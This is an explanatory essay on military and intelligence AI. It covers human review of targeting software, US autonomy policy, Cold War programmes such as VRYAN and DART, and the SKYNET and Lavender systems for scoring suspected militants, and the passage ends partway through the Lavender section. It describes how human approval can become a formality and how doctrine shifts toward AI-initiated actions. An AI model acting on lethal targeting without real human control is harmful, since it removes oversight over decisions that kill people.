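# Military and intelligence use of AI as an instrument of state values, and whether international coordination can restrain it

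## What it means for a state to use AI, and what restraint could cover

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces and intelligence agencies use for work that would otherwise need human perception or judgment, such as recognising a truck in drone video, estimating which of ten thousand phone numbers an analyst should examine, or steering a missile. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and India all use it. Diplomats have discussed limiting some of these uses for more than a decade. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop proposals.

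Much of the vocabulary is American because the United States publishes many of its rules. Its Department of Defense, the Pentagon, has also been called the Department of War since 2025. The Pentagon's AI office now calls itself the Super Intelligence Office, and its press text in Soldier Systems Daily (2026) uses "SI tools" for what most people would call AI tools.

The uses differ in how close they come to violence. Logistics and planning software forecasts which spare parts a fleet will need or compares routes for a convoy, and a mistake there usually wastes money or time. Intelligence software sorts through more video, intercepted calls and satellite pictures than any staff could, and passes a fraction to analysts. Its mistakes are harder to notice because nobody looks at what it left out. Targeting software recommends people, buildings or vehicles to attack, often in order of priority.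 Guidance software inside a drone keeps it on course or on target when the radio link fails. In cyber operations, programs search networks for flaws to exploit or repair.

General-purpose language models, such as the one behind Anthropic's Claude chatbot, can be used for all of these. The same model can summarise a report and help rank targets. Some of the work is routine, such as writing software. Pentagon rules in force since September 2026 require programmers to treat a model's code as unverified and require a person to approve any change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows of a leading language model being used inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

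### Advice, action and the person in between

A decision-support system ranks, predicts or recommends, and leaves the action to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The distinction depends on the human's role and has little to do with the machine's sophistication, so a sophisticated program that produces a target list is decision support, while a simple weapon that dives at any radar it detects is autonomous.

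A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must approve each attack, and a human on the loop if the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A warship's defensive gun needs the second arrangement when missiles arrive faster than a crew could approve shots one by one.

A hypothetical strike shows how practice can be less tidy than these phrases suggest. A command post runs software that combines drone video, phone signals and old reports to score every vehicle in a district on how likely it is to carry a rocket team. The army has set the cut-off at 0.80 and accepts up to five expected civilian deaths per team. A white van scores 0.84, with three bystanders expected to die. An officer's screen shows a still picture of the van, both numbers and a countdown of the forty seconds until the van reaches a tunnel. The officer cannot see that one phone signal raised the score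 the most, or that the phone changed hands last week. Finding out would take ten minutes and a call to an analyst. The officer can approve the strike with one click, but refusing it means explaining later why a rocket team got away.

The officer clicks, adding nothing that the software had not already supplied. Whoever chose the cut-off did more to determine what happened to the van, although on paper the officer decided and the software advised. At forty seconds each, the post can clear ninety such boxes an hour. If the scores are well calibrated, 16 in every 100 vehicles with a score of 0.84 are something else, so about fourteen of the ninety strikes would hit the wrong vehicle, and nothing on the screen would help the officer to catch these errors. If the same officer had two hours to consider the same score, it would serve as advice again.

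Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said AI had cut decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) also quotes Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who asked how far the Pentagon checks the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without such checks, and without counts of how often reviewers overrule the software, outsiders cannot tell whether human review is real or a formality.

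American planners expect the human role to shrink. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The new text describes a future shift from humans who initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", that is, from humans in the loop to humans on the loop. It also warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI output. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That description of current practice can be consistent with the doctrine, because the doctrine's chapter is about the future.

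### How a government's values get into a system

State values are the goals and priorities that a government sets for its forces and agencies, and the harm and expense it will accept in pursuing them, whether or not anyone else thinks these values are good. Several of these values applied in the white van case.

The software looked for rocket teams because an army had chosen that task. Trained on different examples, much the same software could look for deserters, smugglers or people who went to a protest. Making it more accurate would not fix a bad choice of task. Mysyshyn told the commission that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct the assumption.

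Lowering the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.60 lengthens the list, but up to four in ten of the added vehicles will not be rocket teams. Raising it to 0.95 lets more rocket teams escape. Statistics can describe this trade-off, but people must decide how many misidentified vans to accept for each rocket team found. They also choose the ceiling of five civilian deaths. Feldstein argued at the hearing that a machine working to such a ceiling operates within a framework that humans set.

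With language models, values can also enter through training and contracts. A company trains its model to help with some requests and refuse others, and its usage policy prohibits certain uses. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy requires vendors to accept "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under that wording, the law and the government's own reading of it set the limits instead of the vendor.

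AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue. Whose goals those are is a separate question. If the software mistakes a school bus for a launcher, that is a failure of alignment or of plain competence, and better testing might fix it. But if it correctly finds a fighter at home with his family, and correctly reports that the expected deaths fall under the permitted ceiling, it has done what its government wanted. People who condemn that strike disagree with the government, and even perfect alignment would not settle the disagreement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was referring to the first kind of problem when he said in January 2026 that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

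### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It sorts weapons by what the operator does:

| Category | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or the "specific target group"; the weapon may then track them, time the shot and home in |
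| Operator-supervised autonomous | Activates the weapon, watches, and can halt its attacks |
| Autonomous (includes operator-supervised) | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks by itself |

Every weapon in the table must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers must review it. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request operator input. Operators must have controls they can understand, including a clear way to switch functions off.

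Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Several kinds are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects rather than people. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, who was in charge of the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense inferred that either no programme had met the conditions or those that did had received waivers.

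The glossary is more explicit than the policy section about how much failure is acceptable. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and expressly not as reducing risk to the lowest possible level. Apart from the law, the test for an unintended attack is what the state wanted. An attack counts as unintended if it hits something commanders did not mean to hit, or does more collateral damage than the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

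The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, which other policies cover, as Horowitz explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It also does not bind the CIA, an omission that the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises because of the agency's record with armed drones. Systems that are not weapons are excluded too, probably including the software that flagged the white van. A House proposal reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* would make the Pentagon write guidelines for that sort of software.

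The Pentagon has softer guidance for AI in general, six tenets of "responsible AI" set out in a 2021 memo. Congress's audit office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects, some at an early stage, cannot show how common these problems are. Staffing is stronger evidence of a problem, since the group that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

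### "Appropriate levels", and the quarrel over definitions

The directive does not define how much human judgment is appropriate. It sets no minimum time for a review and does not list what the reviewer must be able to see. It also does not require a person to approve each attack, since a commander who chooses when and where to release an autonomous weapon has already exercised some judgment. The vagueness is deliberate. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the right level changes with the setting in which the weapon operates. That is reasonable, because a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea needs different supervision from a drone that hunts people in a city. But it leaves the Pentagon to judge its own compliance, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed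 opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. The revision kept the phrase unchanged, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, described it as a centrepiece of the American position at the UN.

Definitions of autonomous weapons are hard to apply for a related reason. They depend on what a person did, which an observer cannot determine by inspecting the hardware. Tan gives the case of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks seen twenty minutes earlier. A formation is a "specific target group", so the weapon is semi-autonomous. But the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the operator has still selected the targets if the drones now search the area for single tanks, and this affects who is accountable for a mistake.

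Others dispute what counts as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data, picks targets and directs drones meets the directive's test and should count as an autonomous weapon, regardless of which drones it directs. The paper also calls for fielding more autonomy soon, so its wider definition is hardly an attempt to restrict such weapons. Governments have a more direct interest in the definition, because a ban would not cover systems it leaves out.

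A revised directive could settle some of this. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update it. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hasty revision that shortened testing or limited human judgment. Nothing had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting. No announcement seems to have followed by early December, so the 2023 version appears to stand. Without waiting for the revision, the Pentagon plans to have a new command for drones and robots in initial operation by October 2027, according to Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

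### What a limit could apply to

States can agree not to build or hold a class of weapon. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for such a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. It would take effect before any war starts. But a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one, so a banned weapon may look just like a permitted one. The ban also would not cover the strike on the white van, because a person approved it.

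A limit on use lets a state keep a weapon but forbids certain acts with it. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit the use of autonomous weapons against people and confine them to military objectives, which would still allow a ship's gun to shoot at missiles. Rules on use could also cover decision support, for instance by setting a minimum time for review. Compliance would be hard to verify because only the army's own logs would show how long an officer had for the review.

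Third, restraint could cover the development of AI itself, by limiting how capable a system anyone may train for any purpose. Such a limit would work by restricting compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used in training. It would cover general-purpose models, which no list of weapons can, but it would apply to hospitals and laboratories as well as armies. It might also miss much of today's military AI, since the software that steers a drone through its last few hundred metres can run on a small chip. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN that the United States rejects any global scheme for controlling AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the Security Council that same week to work one out.

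## The first decades: machine translation, a Soviet warning model and American war planning

By the mid-1950s, the US armed forces and the CIA were paying for software to translate Russian into English. By 1979 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was running a program that estimated how tempting a target the Soviet Union had become. In the 1980s the Pentagon spent about $1 billion on machines that were supposed to see, reason and advise commanders. Fear of a rival motivated most of the spending on these programs.

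### Russian into English

The idea of machine translation grew out of wartime code-breaking. In 1946 the American mathematician Warren Weaver suggested to Andrew Booth, a British computer pioneer, that code-breakers' methods might detect basic elements common to all languages, according to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960). The CIA was the first government agency to take an interest, in 1951. The Air Force sponsored its first project in 1954, and the Army and Navy began theirs in 1958.

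Most people first heard of machine translation in January 1954, when IBM and Georgetown University showed a program to reporters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian typed in Russian sentences, and a printer produced English ones. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins 2004) describes a program with a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents, and six rules for choosing between the equivalents or changing the word order. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "coal" or "angle". A code on the stem made the program check the next entry. In *ugla* this was the ending *-a*, whose code pointed to the second equivalent, so the program selected "angle". Another rule turned the ending into "of" and moved it in front of the noun.

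This worked because the designers had chosen the sentences and the dictionary together. Nobody had shown that six rules, or even many more, would be enough to translate a real chemistry journal. But newspapers quoted Léon Dostert, the head of the Georgetown team, as saying that machines might be translating in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years".

The sponsors were worried about Soviet science. *The Dostoevsky Machine in Georgetown* (2016) describes machine translation as partly an answer to a perceived crisis over the massive expansion of Soviet science. In 1960 the CIA estimated that Soviet scientists and engineers published about 780 million words a year. American translators got through about 53 million, or 7 percent, a CIA official named Borel told Congress that May (*Machine Translation*, 1960). He also testified that the Soviet translation programme "considerably exceeds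 our own in scope and size", but that a shortage of computer time was keeping the Soviets from putting much of their theory into practice. The Pentagon later started Project Maven, its programme for sorting drone video, because it too was collecting more than its analysts could look at.

The CIA's priorities shaped the work. Georgetown's system processed about 500,000 words of Russian organic chemistry and 200,000 of physics, and the CIA had no comparable interest in novels or newspapers. The agency also decided early to accept errors. Borel said it wanted a usable product soon, even if the translations were far from perfect, and would leave better results to a longer programme.

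By 1964 the Pentagon, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, a civilian research funder, wanted advice on the results of the work they were sponsoring. They turned to the National Academy of Sciences, which set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, put the sponsors' spending so far at almost $20 million, including $11.9 million from the Pentagon.

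The Air Force had a working system by then, at Wright-Patterson base in Ohio. It translated about 100,000 Russian words per working day, but people had to correct the output. In one sample, a passage about cells of different tissues came out as "cages of different fabrics". The average document took 109 days, while a government office that used freelance translators guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days and charged much less. In one test that ALPAC cited, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower.

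ALPAC also concluded that "there is no emergency in the field of translation." The freelance office had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. No intelligence organisation was asking for more money for human translation, and some witnesses said that analysts would not have had time to read more. ALPAC concluded that translators were already covering all the Soviet literature for which there was obvious demand, which would imply that nobody had asked for most of the other 93 percent.

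The report angered people in the field. Ross Macdonald, who ran the Georgetown project, complained to Nelson (1967), a reporter for *Science*, that the committee had not discussed the subject with his team. An official at Oak Ridge National Laboratory told Nelson that 16 to 20 scientists there had used raw machine translations regularly for two years and were satisfied, mainly because the translations came quickly. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that the committee compared the output of general systems, two of them still prototypes, with the hand-picked sentences of 1954. He also thinks American research cost only $12–13 million, since much of the Air Force's money probably went on equipment. But he agrees that the quality was poor and the scepticism justified.

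The ALPAC report ended substantial federal support for machine translation for about twenty years, by Hutchins's reckoning, but despite its reputation it was not solely responsible for the field's decline. Nelson reported that the sponsors had already been losing faith for four or five years, and Georgetown had received no funding since 1963. Projects at two universities lasted into the 1970s, and the Air Force kept translating by machine throughout, evidently because even a bad translation was useful to an analyst who read no Russian. The Air Force ran its old system until 1970 and then switched to SYSTRAN, whose designer, Peter Toma, had once worked on the Georgetown project.

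### VRYAN: the danger of war as a percentage

The KGB wanted its computer model to help judge whether the United States was becoming strong enough to risk a surprise nuclear attack. Much of what is public about the model comes from a top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, published the review after a 12-year fight for its release.

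In the mid-1970s the KGB developed a warning model called VRYAN, an acronym of the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and put it into operation in 1979. It had told the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, that it could no longer assess the balance of power properly without such a model. Western technology was advancing quickly, and relations with Washington were becoming harder to interpret.

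VRYAN held 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know the individual elements, but understood that they covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. From this description, VRYAN seems to have been a very large weighted index, much cruder than what people now call AI. It was still a decision-support system, since it only advised the leadership.

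Its main output was a single number. The program set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale:

| Score | What it meant to the KGB |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

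Because the American figure was fixed, growth in American power appeared as Soviet decline. Suppose Soviet power comes to 54 units and American power to 90. The score is 60, and the Soviet Union is safe. If American power then grows to 120 while Soviet power stays the same, the score drops to 45. A Politburo member could not tell from the score alone whether the Americans had built missiles or their economy had merely had a few good years.

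KGB analysts started from their leadership's fear that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. This premise let them treat a measurement of relative strength as a measurement of danger. But a country can grow stronger without wanting a war, and the model had no obvious way to distinguish strength from intent. The cut-offs were also matters of judgment. The army in the white van example could check its scores against what the vehicles turned out to be, but there had never been an American first strike to check VRYAN against, so the KGB could not know whether 45 was really different from 40.

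If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The review also contains a claim, with its source blacked out, that the Soviet Union would then launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks. The Board was more careful about this than some retellings are. It found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on VRYAN or that anyone had tied the model to military operations. The Politburo received reports once a month, but the Board could not say how much they influenced it.

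It did suggest why the leaders might have believed the number. Almost all of them had trained as engineers, and a model that was supposed to measure something so confusing may have appealed to them. Soviet doctrine held that the side which launched massed nuclear strikes first would gain an overwhelming advantage. The underlying worry had some basis, since similar American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required.

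In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. He made strategic military intelligence their top collection priority. Many of the KGB's specialists on the United States apparently had serious reservations about some of his views, but the order stood, and VRYAN grew from a calculation into a worldwide search for warning signs. This was a risky way to collect evidence, because officers ordered to look for war preparations have a reason to report anything that resembles them.

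In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise did nothing in response. The Board thought this decision was correct but attributed it to instinct, because nobody had given the officers guidance about Soviet fears.

How frightened Soviet leaders were is still disputed. In 1984 US intelligence twice concluded that they saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought the evidence did not support such a categorical judgment, and based part of its own confidence on later information, including reports from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer who defected to Britain. Some historians complain that writers on the war scare keep reusing the same scant evidence. President Reagan wanted to know whether the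 Soviets were bluffing or afraid, and the National Security Archive concluded that they were both. There is stronger evidence that the model existed than that anyone acted because of it.

### Strategic Computing

In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. Japan was an ally, but its firms had taken a large share of the memory-chip market from American ones, and people in Washington feared that the rest of computing would follow. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, responded in October 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next ten years.

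The Japanese threat was partly a selling point. Robert Kahn, who had run DARPA's main computing office since 1979, wanted to restore funding for AI regardless of Japan. Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes Kahn as the programme's visionary and Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, as its salesman. Cooper wanted applications that Congress could picture. DARPA drew the plan as a pyramid, with faster chips near the bottom, new computer designs above them, then abilities such as vision, speech and expert reasoning. The top level held three military applications, one for each of the main services.

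The Army's project was the autonomous land vehicle, a large eight-wheeled box meant to lead to a scout that could find its own way across country. The contractor, Martin Marietta, gave it a video camera and a laser range-finder. The software identified the road mainly by colour, so shadows, mud and changing light could all cause errors. At its first public demonstration, in 1985, the vehicle followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace. Two years later it could manage about 20 kilometres an hour on a road, and in a separate test it slowly crossed a few hundred metres of open ground. It never became a scout, and regular public demonstrations probably did not help, because they rewarded engineers for getting the vehicle round a known course. Roland and Shiman title part of their chapter on it "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". DARPA ended the project in 1988 but continued to fund self-driving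 vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere.

The pilot's associate, designed for the Air Force, was a set of cooperating expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. One assessed threats, one monitored the aircraft's condition, others planned the mission and the tactics, and another selected what the pilot's displays showed. Teams under Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas built versions that ran in simulators, but no fighter carried one into combat. The Army later tried the idea in a helicopter.

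The Navy got the most practical results from its battle management programme, perhaps because much of the work didn't involve combat. At Pacific Fleet headquarters in Hawaii, an expert system tracked the condition and position of ships. When a ship broke down, the system suggested a replacement and showed what the switch would disrupt. Staff officers had been doing this by hand, so they could tell whether a suggestion was sensible. Other programs, which simulated campaigns or helped with tactical decisions aboard an aircraft carrier, produced fewer practical results. The Navy already had a weapon that searched for its own targets, an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile, but later abandoned it.

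Some computer scientists tried to stop the initiative, or at least discredit its premises. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, formed in the early 1980s, argued that expert systems fail in situations their designers did not foresee, and that war consists largely of such situations. Its members were most alarmed by the suggestion in DARPA's plan that missile defence might have to rely almost completely on automated systems because people would be too slow. They did not get the programme cancelled. A change of management in 1987 did more to hurt its AI budget, because the new computing director doubted that the field was ready for large investments.

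The programme did not produce the promised machine intelligence, but it helped pay for parallel computers and for a service that let researchers have experimental chips made cheaply. Roland and Shiman found that even its veterans disagreed about its goals and achievements, though most thought its contribution historic. DARPA commissioned their book and then withdrew the money. According to Roland, the official responsible feared that a favourable account would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one.

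Japan's project ended in 1992 after costing about $400 million and achieving little commercial success. The United States had spent more than twice as much on its response.

### DART and the 30-year claim

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the American plan for a war in the region was still a draft, without a finished schedule for moving the troops. Planners had to work out the schedule while the first units were travelling. That November President George H. W. Bush ordered a second wave, including an armoured corps based in Germany. DARPA's contractors built the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART, in about eight weeks to help plan such moves.

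A deployment schedule is a table with thousands of lines. Each line names a unit or a load of cargo, its size and weight, its starting point and destination, and the earliest and latest dates it may arrive. Planners had been editing these tables on mainframe computers, then submitting the whole plan to a simulation to check whether there were enough ships, aircraft and port space to carry it out. Results could take days, so planners had time to compare very few alternatives.

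DART combined the table, the simulation and a graphical display on one workstation. If a general wants a tank brigade to arrive four days sooner, the planner selects all of the brigade's lines and changes the dates. The program checks that the new dates are consistent, for instance that no battalion has to sail before it reaches the port. It then simulates loading the cargo onto the available ships and shows where the plan fails. Perhaps the brigade now takes the ships that a field hospital needed, and the hospital arrives a week late. The planner can move the hospital to aircraft, or ask the general whether the four days are worth it, and run the simulation again within minutes. The general's priorities still determine who travels first, but DART showed the consequences while there was still time to change those priorities.

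Much of the gain probably came from the database and the display, and a smaller part from AI techniques for planning and scheduling. The contractors could hardly have invented those techniques in eight weeks, but they could draw on years of research that DARPA had already funded, which is a reasonable argument for that funding.

Victor Reis, DARPA's director from April 1990 to June 1991, went further, saying that DART had repaid everything the agency had spent on AI in 30 years. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig repeat the claim in their standard AI textbook, attributing it to DARPA. In one common version, DART did this within months, which would mean that almost all the savings came from the Gulf deployment. In another, it took until 1995, so the savings could include four years of later operations and exercises.

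No detailed calculation behind either version seems to be public, but a rough one shows what the faster version would require. Suppose DARPA had spent $500 million on AI over the 30 years. That may well be too low, since Strategic Computing alone cost about $1 billion, though a good part of that went on chips and computer designs. A thousand planners at $50,000 a year would have cost $25 million over six months, so even if DART had replaced all of them, it would have recovered only a twentieth of the $500 million. The rest would have to come from hiring fewer ships and aircraft, or from less time waiting in port. Calculating those savings would require an estimate of what the deployment would have cost without DART, and DART arrived only after the first wave had largely moved.

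The savings may still have been large, since moving an armoured corps is expensive and a bad schedule wastes a lot of shipping. But the claim came from the head of the agency that had spent the money, when the end of the Cold War was squeezing defence budgets. It is stronger evidence that DARPA was pleased with DART than that the sum is right. The version of the claim that ends in 1995 is easier to believe, though no better documented.

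Even without the 30-year claim, DART was the clearest success of these decades. Planners wanted it and used it in a real war, and the Pentagon kept it afterwards. It also had an easier job than VRYAN or the land vehicle. The number of ships and the weights of their loads were known, and a planner who distrusted the result could look up the line that caused it. If the schedule was wrong, a ship would fail to appear in port and someone would report it.

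## Scoring people as suspected militants: the NSA's SKYNET and Israel's Lavender

Intelligence agencies that score people by their phone records seldom discover their mistakes as easily as DART's planners did. If an agency watches or kills the wrong man, its own score may be the only evidence about him, and later events may never show that the score was wrong.

The public knows of at least two such systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, built SKYNET to search Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like al-Qaeda's couriers. According to officers who worked with Lavender, Israeli intelligence used it to rate how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Both were decision-support systems. The Israeli officers described bombing homes based on Lavender's ratings, while the documents on SKYNET show only that it gave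 analysts leads.

### How SKYNET turned phone records into scores

Al-Qaeda's leaders distrusted phones and sent many messages by courier. The CIA found Osama bin Laden by tracking one of his couriers, partly through calling patterns, according to The Intercept (2015). The Intercept published two sets of SKYNET slides leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The slides date from the years around bin Laden's death in 2011, when the NSA was looking for more couriers.

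SKYNET started with phone metadata, which records who called whom, when, and through which cell tower, but not what was said. The slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) describe bulk call records flowing from major Pakistani phone companies. The NSA had records for about 55 million "selectors", or phone identifiers, that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. Selectors only roughly correspond to people, since some people own several SIM cards and some families share one.

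The program then reduced each phone's history to 80 numbers, known as features. These included how many different towers the phone had used, whether it travelled overnight or visited airports, whether it mostly received calls, and how often its owner swapped SIM cards or switched it off. A phone that went from Peshawar to Lahore every other week, stayed one night and hardly ever made a call would look like a courier's, though a lorry driver with little credit might use a phone in the same way.

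To identify couriers, the program needed known examples, and the NSA had seven. The program's first method averaged the known couriers' features and measured how close every other phone was to that average. This worked badly, because identifying half of the couriers required flagging 20 percent of everyone else.

A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, did much better. Each tree classifies a phone using a series of yes-or-no questions, which might be whether it used more than 40 towers in a month and then whether it made fewer than five calls. The program builds each tree from a different random selection of phones and features, and a phone's score is roughly the share of trees that classify it as a courier's.

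The agency tested the method by leaving out one courier at a time, training on the other six, and comparing the omitted courier's score with those of 100,000 random Pakistani phones, whose users it assumed were all innocent. With the cut-off set to miss half the couriers, the NSA's *SKYNET* slides report a false-alarm rate of 0.18 percent. Analysts then added training examples from NSA reports containing the word "courier", and the rate fell to 0.008 percent.

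Both rates are less reliable than they look. In Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, Patrick Ball, a data scientist who criticised the program, pointed out that the test used only seven known couriers. With so few, catching one more or one fewer changes the share caught by 14 percentage points. The lower false-alarm rate comes to eight phones out of 100,000. If the seven worked for the same leaders and travelled similar routes, the test may mostly have measured how well the program could find a known courier's colleagues.

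### Why a low false-alarm rate can still produce a bad list

Even if the rates are right, an analyst still needs to know how many of the flagged phones belong to couriers, which depends heavily on how many couriers there are. Nobody outside al-Qaeda knew that number, so the table below uses assumed values. In every row, the program catches half of the couriers.

| Couriers among 55 million phones (assumed) | False-alarm rate | Innocent phones flagged | Couriers flagged | Share of flagged phones that are couriers' |
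|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 99,000 | 500 | About 1 in 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.008% | 4,400 | 500 | About 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 0.008% | 4,400 | 50 | About 1 in 90 |

The program in the first row clears 99.82 percent of innocent phones, yet almost everyone on its list is innocent. Couriers are so rare that even a tiny fraction of everyone else outnumbers them. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Better software helps, but nine-tenths of the people on the list in the second row would still be innocent.

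The NSA could use only part of the list. It looked at the 500 highest-scoring phones and found that it already had 21 of them under surveillance, when a random 500 would have included fewer than one. The slides present this as a sign that the work was "on the right track". It is some evidence of that, since the program had clearly found a pattern that interested the agency. But the NSA was comparing the program's results with its own earlier suspicions, and the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service as well as supposed militants.

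The highest-scoring traveller between Peshawar and Lahore was probably Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed bin Laden and received his taped messages. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. He already had a number on an American watch list, so the suspicion did not begin with SKYNET. In a narrow sense the program worked, because a reporter who meets militants travels and uses a phone much as a courier does, but metadata could not show why Zaidan made his trips.

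A list on which nine names in ten are wrong can be useful if analysts only use it to decide whom to look at next, but a strike based on it would be indefensible. The second set of slides describes a "human in the loop" who studies the travel reports and sets priorities. When the list is used this way, the innocent people on it lose some privacy, as all 55 million phone users did when the agency acquired their records.

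Nobody has shown that the United States carried out a strike based on a SKYNET score alone. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", so phone data of some kind contributed to killings. But according to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt*, it is much more likely that analysts combined such scores with other intelligence. A courier is also more useful alive, because following him may lead to the people who send him.

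The legal question is how much doubt a commander may accept. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The Pentagon, in its law-of-war manual at the time, rejected any such legal presumption and told commanders to decide in good faith on the information they had. Neither rule sets a percentage, so a government has to choose one, even if only implicitly.

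### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The attack killed about 1,200 people in Israel. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes a program that learned the traits of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants.

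Lavender's features resembled SKYNET's. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and suggests features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. These are poor clues during a bombardment, when civilians flee their homes and lose or lend their phones. One officer said most of Lavender's mistakes came from militants who had given their phones to a son, a brother or a stranger.

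Before the war, Israel reserved the bombing of private homes for senior commanders, and officers spent a long time confirming each one's identity. After 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as such a target, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, many of whom Israel had never tracked. About two weeks into the war, officers checked a sample of several hundred of Lavender's identifications, found 90 percent correct, and received approval to use its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

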